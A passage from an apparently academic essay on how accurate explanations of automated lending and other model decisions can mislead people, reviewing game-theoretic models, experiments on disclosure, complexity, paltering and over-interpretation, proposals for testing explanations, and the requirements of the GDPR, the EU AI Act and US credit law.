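Suppose Alice also hears from Carol, the rival explainer whom Watson and Floridi propose, and Carol is a lawyer who earns a fee if Alice sues. The bank says "because of your finances" and Carol says "because of your race". If Alice takes both explanations literally, she can rule out three of the four lending rules she was considering and conclude that the bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy.

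Carol may not always be able to find the evidence. Suppose Alice is equally likely to face a bank that considered race or one that did not, and both kinds say "finances". If race counted, Carol proves it half the time. If Alice fully trusts the bank, she sues only when Carol has proof. This happens in a quarter of all cases, and Alice gains 5 each time, for an average of 1.25. That is still less than the average of 2 she would get by always suing if nobody told her anything.

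A sceptical Alice would have sued anyway, so Carol does not change Alice's decision. If Carol finds nothing, Alice's credence that race counted falls from one half to one third, which is still high enough to sue. Carol's silence would deter Alice only if Carol could find the evidence more than 80 per cent of the time. A rival of moderate ability therefore mainly helps people who trust the bank too much, which fits the earlier result about competing informants.

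Carol can also be selective. In the postcode example, she could tell Alice that race has a Shapley value of −15, and the bank could tell her it is 0. Both numbers are correct, so neither side can prove the other wrong, and Alice still has to work out which one is relevant to her case.

A debate can help even when the listener has time to check very little, but in one simple case it helps only a little. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein consider five facts, each favouring one side or the other, with all 32 combinations equally likely. The listener wants to agree with the side that most of the facts favour, but she can learn only two of the facts.

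If a single advocate could win by showing any two favourable facts, he would win wrongly in 10 of the 32 cases. The listener can reduce this to four by dividing the facts into a group of two and a group of three, and requiring both facts to come from the same group. Any three favourable facts include such a pair, so the advocate still wins whenever he should. If the advocate instead shows one fact, and a rival must answer with one from a list that depends on the advocate's choice, the best set of lists reduces the mistakes to three.

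Carol might not need access to the model if she could compare applicants. Bordt and colleagues mention that people could pool the decisions and explanations they receive. At Watson and Floridi's bank, a single poor white borrower would be enough to show Alice that race affects the bank's decisions. But with 20 independent yes-or-no features, each evenly split, two applicants would match on everything except race only about once in 524,000 comparisons. Carol would therefore usually need to run the model herself, and a bank that is hiding something has good reason to refuse.

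## Experiments with accurate but complex or irrelevant information

How often accurate statements mislead depends on how people respond to silence, complexity and irrelevant detail. The unravelling argument holds only if explainees treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which an explainer could reveal private information or stay silent. Explainers revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected explainees to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

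Many explainees were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. When they learned the truth after every round, behaviour moved towards full disclosure. People can apparently learn to be sceptical of silence, but they don't reliably start that way, and Alice may never find out the truth about even one refusal. Explainees did not become noticeably more sceptical when they could consult each other or when the game had a realistic setting. Explainers were also partly responsible for the missing disclosure, because those with middling news would have earned more by revealing it more often.

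### Reports that take effort to read

In a second experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), the explainer could not stay silent. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the explainer. The explainee then guessed the number. She earned more the closer her guess was, while the explainer earned more the higher she guessed. He had to report the number truthfully, but he could either show it as it was or split it into as many as 20 parts. If he chose 20, she saw 20 numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to it, and had 60 seconds to respond.

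The main sessions had 294 participants, none older than 25. They switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. If complex reports leave enough doubt about the number, then under unravelling, every explainer with a number above 1 should report it simply. But over half of the explainers' reports had more than five parts.

| True number | How explainers reported it | Average error in the guess |
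|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 72% used 15 or more parts | +1.18 |
| 2 | over 72% used 15 or more parts | +0.94 |
| 9 | over 72% used five or fewer parts | −0.37 |
| 10 | over 72% used five or fewer parts | −0.40 |

Honest addition errors would produce part of this pattern, since a wrong guess about a 1 must be too high and a wrong guess about a 10 must be too low. The overall averages are better evidence. For reports with 16 to 20 parts, the true number averaged 3.63 and explainees' guesses averaged 4.19.

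Explainers with low numbers therefore benefited from complexity, but it did not mislead explainees on average in the sense used here. Without a report, a guess of 5 would miss the true number by 2.5 on average. After a 20-part report, guesses missed by about 1.3. The complex reports were less informative than a simple one would have been, but much more useful than no report.

Feedback had solved the problem with silence, but it did not solve the problem with complex reports. Explainees made smaller mistakes as the rounds went on, but explainers with low numbers kept using complex reports, and explainees kept guessing too high.

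### Knowing the trick and still falling for it

Most participants knew that complexity was bad news, and if anything they overestimated how bad it was. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what number complex reports usually stood for, the average answer was 2.51, lower than the true average of 3.63. Only 12.6 per cent gave an answer that was too high. A failure to realise why someone would choose a complex report therefore does not seem to explain the explainees' behaviour.

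Many of them also overrated their arithmetic. In some sessions, 160 participants took a paid test in which they added up four sets of 20 numbers. About 34 per cent got all four right, but 42 per cent thought they had. A third overestimated their own score, by an average of 1.5 questions. Participants were much better at judging other people, predicting on average that others would get 2.69 right, exactly the true average.

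Overconfidence of this kind can keep someone from using what she knows about the explainer's motives. If she adds up a 20-part report and gets 7, she should suspect that she added wrong, because explainers with a 7 rarely make their reports so complex. But if she is sure of her arithmetic, she guesses 7 anyway. The overconfident reader of the clause about exit fees made the same mistake.

Jin and colleagues found that participants who were more naive about complexity, or more overconfident, overestimated by more. In their model of how explainees form guesses, correct beliefs about explainers and perfect updating did not produce the overly high guesses for middling numbers. Making 12.6 per cent of explainees naive did not produce them either, but adding the overconfidence observed in the arithmetic test did.

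The cause is less certain than the effect. In an earlier draft, Jin, Luca and Martin attributed the effect to overconfidence and concluded that participants correctly understood why explainers chose complexity. In the published version (2022), they say that naivety could also play a part. They asked about beliefs only at the end and did not pay for accurate answers, so the answers may not match what participants believed while playing.

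Evidence on whether complexity raises prices is mixed. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kalaycı and Potters in which sellers chose both the price and the complexity of a product. Buyers made more mistakes with complex products, and prices were higher. But in an experiment by Sitzia and Zizzo, sellers did not charge more for complex products, although buyers seemed to buy more of them.

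Outside the laboratory, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of an American firm who chose from a large menu of health plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs. According to Jin and colleagues, most employees chose a plan that would cost them more than another on the menu however much care they needed, and the extra spending came to 24 per cent of their premiums. People can therefore make expensive mistakes with accurate information. But none of these employees had a simpler menu for comparison, so the study does not show how much of the extra spending was due to complexity.

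### Using the truth to mislead

The participants in these games could only choose how much to reveal or how hard it would be to read. In ordinary conversation, an explainer can also pick a true statement because of what the listener will infer from it. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering. Their example is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months before, so the statement was literally true, but many viewers inferred that there had never been one.

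In another of their examples, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate. While negotiating her pay, he tells her he received more than 100 applications and interviewed the ten strongest applicants. She may conclude that he has good alternatives. He is relying on her assumption that the number of applicants is relevant to how badly he needs her.

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, some of them with experienced negotiators. According to Time, more than 1,750 people took part, and over half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. Negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied outright, and they tended to claim more value than those who told the truth. But their negotiations were more likely to end without a deal.

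Palterers defended themselves by saying they had told the truth, and thought paltering more ethical than lying. Their targets cared about having been misled and, once they learned what had happened, judged palterers about as harshly as liars, which the palterers did not anticipate. Targets also thought it worse to palter in reply to a direct question, as Alice's bank did, than to volunteer a misleading truth.

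These experiments are direct evidence that people use true statements to mislead and can profit from it. But they mainly compare a palter with the full truth, so the results fit Sobel's standard for deception better than the definition of misleading used here. An experiment would need a group that heard nothing to show that a palter leaves its target worse off than silence.

A seller's silence can harm a buyer who does not know what to ask. Rogers and colleagues describe a negotiation experiment by Schweitzer and Croson about a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault unless buyers asked about it directly. When asked, they were much more likely to admit it, although some lied.

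Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paltering paper, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a web page about the origin of the paltering paper's data, three of her four co-authors state that she helped collect data only for the second pilot study. The fourth says he doesn't know. If the three are right, she didn't help collect data for any of the six main experiments.

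### Irrelevant facts and empty explanations

Irrelevant facts can also weaken the effect of relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), in *The Dilution Effect*, asked participants to make predictions about people from short descriptions. When the descriptions included irrelevant facts as well as relevant ones, participants made less extreme predictions than from the relevant facts alone.

By Bayes' rule, a fact that is equally likely whichever hypothesis is true should not change anyone's credence. Suppose one relevant fact raises Alice's credence that race counted from 50 to 80 per cent. Adding two irrelevant facts should leave it at 80 per cent, but if she assigns 50 per cent to each of them and averages the three figures, her credence falls to 60 per cent. Averaging is only one possible account of the effect, but it shows how a bank could admit the important reason and still weaken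 its effect on Alice by adding other reasons that are true and harmless.

This experiment tests irrelevance better than the paltering experiments do, because the comparison group received the same useful information without the irrelevant additions. However, it measured predictions, so it does not show how often dilution would change an important decision.

Explanations with no useful content can affect trust. Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied "placebic" explanations, which appear to explain a system's recommendation but give no real reason for it. Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations. This result doesn't show that anyone acted on a bad recommendation, because trust is neither a belief about how the system works nor a decision.

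### What people like in an explanation

People often like detail, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is simple or relevant enough. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested explanations from a reasoning system that draws conclusions about events such as illegal fishing and heavy fog. They wrote rules that removed trivial logical steps, the general principles that link facts to conclusions, and background knowledge. Participants saw a shorter and a longer explanation side by side and rated each on whether it was satisfying, complete, detailed enough and trustworthy, and whether it helped them understand the conclusion.

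The analysis covers 111 of the 123 people recruited online. In 10 of 18 comparisons, they rated the longer explanation significantly higher on all five questions. Blom and colleagues used a loose significance threshold that would produce about nine false positives in 90 tests, but these ten comparisons alone gave 50 significant results.

The preference for detail had limits. Participants gained nothing from repetition or from being reminded that 35 degrees is greater than 25, but they valued the principles that connected the facts, such as why certain conditions cause fog. Five experts with a defence background responded in much the same way, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

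All the material in this study played some part in the system's reasoning. Blom and colleagues also describe experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, in which participants preferred detailed explanations even when they considered the details causally irrelevant. Other research has found a preference for simple explanations, especially when people have no information about how probable each is. These preferences don't show which explanation would lead to a better decision, and Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how people perceived the explanations.

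Longer answers may also make people too confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. This suggests that people treat length as a sign of quality, although some of the answers were wrong, so the experiment did not test accurate explanations alone.

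### Feeling that one understands

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied whether people overrate what they learn from accurate explanations. Psychologists had already found an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people rate their knowledge of things like bicycles lower after trying to explain how they work. Chromik and colleagues asked participants to act as lenders on a fictional website. A model predicted each borrower's chance of defaulting, and a table used coloured shading to show each feature's Shapley value.

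Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. One group of 40 worked with a supervisor present, and another group of 107 worked online.

| When they rated their understanding | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| after seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| after exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| after writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
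| after answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group felt they understood more after seeing the explanations. But on the eight-question test, which mostly asked them to predict the model's output, they averaged only 2.66 correct answers and the supervised group averaged 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

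The classic effect appeared only in part, since writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings of the supervised group but not those of the online group. The study did not test anyone before they saw the Shapley values, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved or reduced their actual understanding. It does show that people who had just studied accurate explanations thought they understood the model better than they did.

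### Inferring what the explanation does not say

A trusting Alice goes wrong by drawing a false conclusion from a true statement, and one experiment comes close to testing this. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, accurate explanations of models that predicted the risk of various diseases. After each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation showed to be true or false and one that it left open, for which the correct response was always "cannot infer from the explanation".

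For example, one explanation was a chart showing how a prediction would change with two of the model's seven inputs, body mass index and glucose. Participants then judged whether these were the most influential inputs. The chart didn't show this, but someone might infer that they were by assuming the explainer would choose the most important inputs to show.

Participants correctly judged 85 per cent of the statements that this kind of chart settled. The figure was 68 per cent for explanations that ranked the inputs by importance, 53 per cent for counterfactual explanations and 50 per cent for a description of the model's structure. Participants did much worse on statements that the explanations left open. They did best with counterfactual explanations, but still recognised only 39 per cent of the time that the explanation did not settle the statement. Random guessing would have scored 33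 per cent.

People who made this mistake were more confident than those who avoided it. Participants who better understood the information in an explanation, as measured by the first kind of question, did not do significantly better on the second kind.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are more misleading, but their results only partly support this. Participants over-interpreted the two easiest explanations more than the counterfactual ones, but not significantly more than the description of the model's structure, which was the hardest to understand. Some participants may also have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up.

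The study measured whether participants' beliefs were unwarranted, not whether they were false. The two measurements in the chart may have been the most influential, and a participant who assumed so would then have been right by luck. The study also did not have participants make any decisions based on their inferences.

### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that an accurate explanation can lead people to make worse decisions than no explanation. Across several preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight of the apartment's features. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction from those features, and others saw only the prediction.

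Participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output, so they had a good explanation by the standard of answering what-if questions. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than other participants did, although one might expect people to rely more on a model they understand.

The model made large mistakes on some unusual apartments. Participants who could see how it worked were less likely to notice and correct these mistakes than those who saw only its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded participants, so they paid less attention to the apartment's unusual features. When the researchers pointed out these features, the disadvantage disappeared.

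This result passes the decision test for a misleading explanation because the comparison group saw the same prediction without an explanation. The numbers on the screen described the model accurately, and nobody had chosen them to deceive. The harm arose because participants stopped looking at other information. It occurred only when the model was badly wrong, so the result does not show that revealing a model's workings generally leads to worse decisions.

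### Predictions that still rest on models

These experiments separately support several steps in the theory. People often fail to draw the sceptical inference, they trust their own reading of complex reports too much, and they infer things that an accurate explanation leaves open. But none of the experiments gives refused applicants one of two equally simple and accurate reasons and then lets them choose what to do, as a direct test of counterfactual eclipse would have to.

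The experiments also do not test the prediction that an irrelevant answer does more harm when the explainee thinks the explainer is more helpful. An experimenter could give every participant the same true sentence about a refusal, tell some that an adviser working for them had chosen it, tell others that the bank had, and tell a third group nothing. If the model of the trusting explainee is right, those told that the adviser chose it should be the least likely to contest a refusal in which race was a factor.

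## Designing explanations to be simple and relevant

Some explainers mislead because they misjudge what the explainee needs or can follow, and others because they gain from misleading. Both problems have possible remedies in the models, but each remedy works only under certain conditions.

### Asking before explaining

A well-meaning explainer should first ask what the explainee expected to happen and what she has to decide. Watson and Floridi's game requires this information, and Harding and colleagues' thatched roof example shows what can go wrong without it. The neighbour who mentions the drought helps a man thinking of moving away, but harms one thinking of replacing his roof.

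Assuming that everyone asks for the most common reason can be worse than saying nothing. Suppose 80 of 100 refused applicants want to know how to get a loan next time. The other 20 want to know whether to sue over race, which did count in the decision. A clerk assumes that they all want to reapply and tells them only about money. This is worth 1 to each of the 80, but each of the 20 gives up a lawsuit worth 5, so the applicants lose 20 in total. If the clerk had asked what they wanted to know, he could have told the 20 about race. They would have sued as planned, and the total gain would have been 80.

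Asking an explainee what she wants to decide does not help if she hasn't realised what is at stake. If Alice has never thought of discrimination, she will say that she wants to reapply. The explainer may therefore need to cover some decisions she hasn't mentioned, especially where she has legal rights. Asking is also risky when the explainer's interests differ from hers, because a bank that learns she may sue will know what to leave out of its explanation.

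### Testing simplicity with new questions

People often prefer longer explanations and overrate how well they understand them, so neither an explanation's length nor people's satisfaction with it shows whether it is simple enough. A better test, in the spirit of Watson and Floridi's simplicity score, is whether the recipient can answer new what-if questions.

Asking people to predict a bank's decisions is a poor test of understanding if the bank refuses 90 per cent of applicants, because someone who has understood nothing can get 90 per cent right by always answering "refuse". It is better to describe an applicant, change one detail, and ask whether the decision would change. If the right answer is yes half the time, guessing scores only 50 per cent.

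The tester should mark the answers against the original model. Watson and Floridi mark them against Bob's simplified model, so Alice can get a perfect score even if that model leaves out something important. The correct answer to some questions should be "the explanation doesn't settle this", since participants in Xuan and colleagues' study usually failed to recognise such questions.

An explainee can pass the test and still make a bad decision. In the apartment experiment, participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes. The test also takes the explainee's time. An explainer can test the explanation on other people instead, but the results will apply to the explainee only if she understands it about as well as they do.

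### When shortening removes the decisive fact

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns more than €40,000, unless they have changed jobs in the past six months. Of every 100 applicants, 60 earn enough, and 4 of those 60 have just changed jobs. A designer could shorten the explanation of this rule by leaving out either condition.

| Short version | Applicants it is wrong about |
|---|---|
| "We lend to anyone who earns more than €40,000" | 4 in 100 |
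| "We lend to anyone who hasn't changed jobs in the past six months" | up to 40 in 100 |

A designer who accepts an error of 5 per cent will choose the version about income because it is short, easy to apply, and accurate within that limit.

One loan applicant earns €45,000 and has a job offer that she must answer before she can apply for the loan. The new job is worth 2 to her and the loan is worth 10. She is sure she would get the loan if she stayed in her current job, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would not get it if she moved. Moving has an expected utility of 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9, compared with 10 for staying, so she plans to stay.

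The bank then gives her the version about income and adds, correctly, that it holds for 96 applicants in 100. She applies this figure to herself and calculates that moving is worth 2 + 0.96 × 10 = 11.6. She takes the job, the bank refuses her, and she ends up with 2 instead of 10.

The error rate was right on average, but the short version was wrong about every high earner who had just changed jobs. She was about to become one. A test on ten random past applicants would have missed the problem about two times in three. Asking "What if I change jobs?" and checking the answer against the bank's model would have revealed it at once.

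The bank could have told her, "You earn enough, but don't change jobs before you apply." This is hardly longer than the version that misled her, but the bank would have needed to know about the job offer to include the warning. Even an accurate explanation can hide what matters, as "because of your finances" did, so a designer can't decide which fact to keep by measuring accuracy alone.

### What a simplified model is worth

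Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, study how much a simplified model can help someone who could never understand the real one. The decision-maker can understand only a limited family of models, such as straight lines. They define an explainer as a fixed method that assigns a model from this family to every possible real model. It must leave models already in the family unchanged. It must also be linear, meaning that its explanation of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their separate explanations. Ordinary least squares, which picks the model with the smallest average squared error, meets both conditions. They also discuss LIME and Shapley values as linear methods.

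Many models can have the same explanation. The decision-maker therefore rules out only the models that don't fit the explanation and chooses the action with the best guaranteed result across the rest.

One of their examples is a regulator who must decide whether to allow self-driving cars. Suppose there are five equally common levels of visibility, from clear air (1) to dense fog (5), and the cars have these net benefits:

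| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| actual net benefit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| least-squares line | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The line is wrong at four of the five levels, but its average is exactly right. If the regulator cares only about the average, she can treat the line as if it were the true model and will allow the cars, just as she would if she understood the real model. Yang and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit always leads such a regulator to the same decision as the real model, because its errors cancel out on average.

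The result also requires inputs and outputs to affect her payoff separately. If benefits and harms in dense fog count three times as much as elsewhere, the true average is −0.4 but the line gives 1.2, so she would allow the cars when she should not. The analyst must also fit the line to the same mix of weather that matters to her. Yang and colleagues show that even a tiny mismatch can make the line useless to her, because an enormous loss could occur in a slightly underrepresented weather condition.

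The result also fails if she cares about the worst case. Suppose she will allow the cars only if their net benefit never falls below −3. The line's lowest value is −2, so she would wrongly allow them if she took it literally. The regulator in Yang and colleagues' model knows that the same line fits models with any value in dense fog, so she avoids this mistake but learns nothing useful from the line. Yang and colleagues prove that no explainer can help her, however large the family of models she understands, as long as a finite list of numbers can describe each model in it. The same is true if she is sufficiently unsure how common each kind of weather is and wants to guard against every possibility.

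These results also matter for a single applicant, who needs to know about her own case. Yang and colleagues show that at almost every input, any output is consistent with the explanation. Even a method that is exactly right for the applicant as she is now would leave the answer to a what-if question uncertain. A regression that is perfect for setting one policy for everyone may therefore be a poor guide for any particular person.

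This pessimism depends on treating every conceivable model as possible, however extreme its outputs. In the car example, a regulator who guards against the worst case must then assume an unlimited loss from allowing the cars, with or without an explanation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may help if theory rules out some models. Suppose the regulator knows that the benefit never rises as visibility gets worse. She can then prove from the line that the benefit in dense fog is at least −6. If she can accept anything above −7, she can now safely allow the cars.

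They also suggest giving her a recommendation instead of an explanation. If the adviser knows the model and her payoffs, a recommendation always leaves her as well off as if she had understood the model, and it takes no effort to interpret. But a single recommendation may not suit people with different aims. The adviser's interests may also conflict with hers. If a bank recommended that Alice not sue it, for example, she would gain little from that advice. Yang and colleagues leave explainers with conflicting interests to future work.

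### Scoring relevance by decisions

Many people use explanations to decide one case at a time, unlike Yang and colleagues' regulator, who makes one choice for all cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging such explanations by how much they improve decisions. Their score uses what turned out to be true, so an explanation cannot score well just because it contains good news.

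In Guo and colleagues' main example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. The table uses invented scores to show what the researchers measure.

| Who decides, and with what information | Average score |
|---|---|
| an ideal reasoner who knows only how common the disease is | 0.50 |
| an ideal reasoner who sees what doctors decided without the explanation | 0.56 |
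| an ideal reasoner who sees the full patient records | 0.60 |
| real doctors without the explanation | 0.54 |
| real doctors with the explanation | 0.57 |

From these scores they calculate three values:

- The theoretic value is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, the most that anyone could gain from using the records perfectly.
- The human-complementary value is 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04, the part of that gain that the doctors' own decisions do not already capture.
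- The behavioural value is 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03, the measured effect of giving doctors the explanation.

The behavioural value is the decision test averaged over many cases, and it can be negative. Researchers can use the other two values to judge whether a study is worth running. If an ideal reasoner could gain almost nothing from the records, no explanation of them is likely to help much. Guo and colleagues estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12 from real hospital records. However, they simulated the doctors' decisions, and the explanations they tested added little to those decisions.

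They also prove that an explanation calculated from a case's features and the model's prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help only people who would otherwise not use that information fully. This result doesn't seem to apply to Alice, because the ideal reasoner knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related, whereas Alice is trying to find out how the bank's model works. Even if she reasoned perfectly, she could still learn something from the explanation "because of your race".

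Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their accuracy improved by 10 percentage points when the words that mattered most to a model were highlighted, and by 8 when they were shown similar reviews. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, because the explanations contained little that people had not already worked out. They also cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

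However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also improved accuracy, by 7 points. A better score therefore doesn't prove that people learned anything from an explanation's content. An experimenter needs to compare the explanation with a meaningless one as well as with none.

In a further test, a language model standing in for a person had to tell whether a second model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of patterns in the second model's internal activity. An ideal reasoner gained almost nothing from seeing more than three patterns, but the stand-in kept improving up to five. The result may not hold for people, but it suggests that the shortest explanation sufficient for an ideal reasoner may be too short for a real one.

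Scoring explanations by the decisions readers make can hide serious harm to a few people when the scores are averaged. If an explanation leaves 90 readers better off by 1 point each and another 10 worse off by 5 points each, its average score is still +0.4. The evaluator also has to know the truth and choose which decision to score. A bank could show that its explanations help people reapply without testing whether those explanations also deter justified lawsuits.

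Guo and colleagues suggest that evaluators who don't know people's payoffs check every threshold at which someone might change her mind. In Watson and Floridi's example, Alice's threshold is a one in six chance that race was the cause. If one explanation is at least as informative as another at every threshold, an ideal reasoner will do at least as well with it in any decision that depends on the same yes-or-no question. Real readers may do worse with it if they find it harder to understand.

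### When the explainer has a stake

These methods assume that someone wants the explainee to decide well. If the explainer does not, one remedy is to require the explainer to disclose which other accurate explanations were available. When the bank mentions only money, a trusting Alice concludes that race played no part in the decision. She could not conclude this if the bank also had to say that the decision would have been different if she were of another race.

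A complete list could be too long to use, since Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 explanations for each borrower. The bank could instead list each feature that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different. With 20 features, the list would have at most 20 entries, and for Watson and Floridi's bank it would have two. But it would miss combinations of features, including those that stand in for race. It would also be empty for many decisions by models like the random forest in Bordt and colleagues' breast cancer example, where no single change was enough. Someone with access to the model would also have to check that the bank had left nothing out.

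A regulator can also fix the format in advance. In Yang and colleagues' account, the decision-maker can rule out some models only because she knows which method produced the explanation. She loses this advantage if the explainer picks the method after seeing the results.

For the bank that uses postcodes but not race, in a town where the two are correlated, one version of Shapley values gives race −15 points and another gives it 0. If banks can choose the version, this bank will publish 0, and so will a bank whose decisions are unrelated to race. If every bank must use the version that reflects the correlation, only the second bank can publish 0. The first bank may still be able to get round the rule by switching to an equally accurate model whose explanation looks better in the required format.

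A fixed format also stops the explainer from tailoring his answer to each person. Suppose 100 applicants have good discrimination cases. Half would give up only if the bank mentioned nothing but money, and the other half only if it sent them forty pages. A bank that must use the same format for everyone can deter 50 of them, while a bank that can choose the format and knows what would deter each applicant can deter all 100. But a fixed format would also stop a helpful bank from warning the applicant with the job offer.

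A reasonable compromise is to require the bank to give every applicant the same basic statement and then answer any questions accurately. Each applicant can then tailor the explanation herself. This works best when she knows what to ask, or when the bank has to correct her mistakes, as the most demanding of Asher and colleagues' rules requires.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers and courts have set their own standards for simplicity and relevance.

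| Law | Simplicity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | concise and intelligible; a complex formula is not enough | how the system used the person's data, and how different data would have changed the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | clear and meaningful | the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | no set maximum, but the official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant | the specific, principal reasons for the refusal |

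Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case of the refused phone customer. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, a Vienna court had thought the customer should receive the formula behind the credit score, among other things.

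The Court of Justice said that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to a passage quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. This wording matches Article 12 of the GDPR. The court ruled out both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step.

The ruling deals well with explanations that are too complex, but less well with irrelevant ones. A company can explain how different data would have changed the result and still choose which changes to mention. The court's approach to trade secrets may help by letting someone outside the company see what it left out. CDBF reports that a company can still have to give trade secrets to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

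The American rule partly determines the format, since a lender may not omit a principal reason. But whether a reason is "principal" depends on how much it affected the lender's decision, not on how much it would affect the applicant's. A lender that stopped at four reasons might leave out race if it had the fifth-largest effect, even though race could be the only reason that mattered to an applicant deciding whether to sue.

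*Article 86* of the AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, so the right should cover many loan refusals.

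It is less clear when applicants can use Article 86. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But in 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind, including their definition, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already, although the definition it relies on is not. Under the same timetable, the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market by that December only if their design later changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its existing lending model could argue that it does not have to give these explanations.
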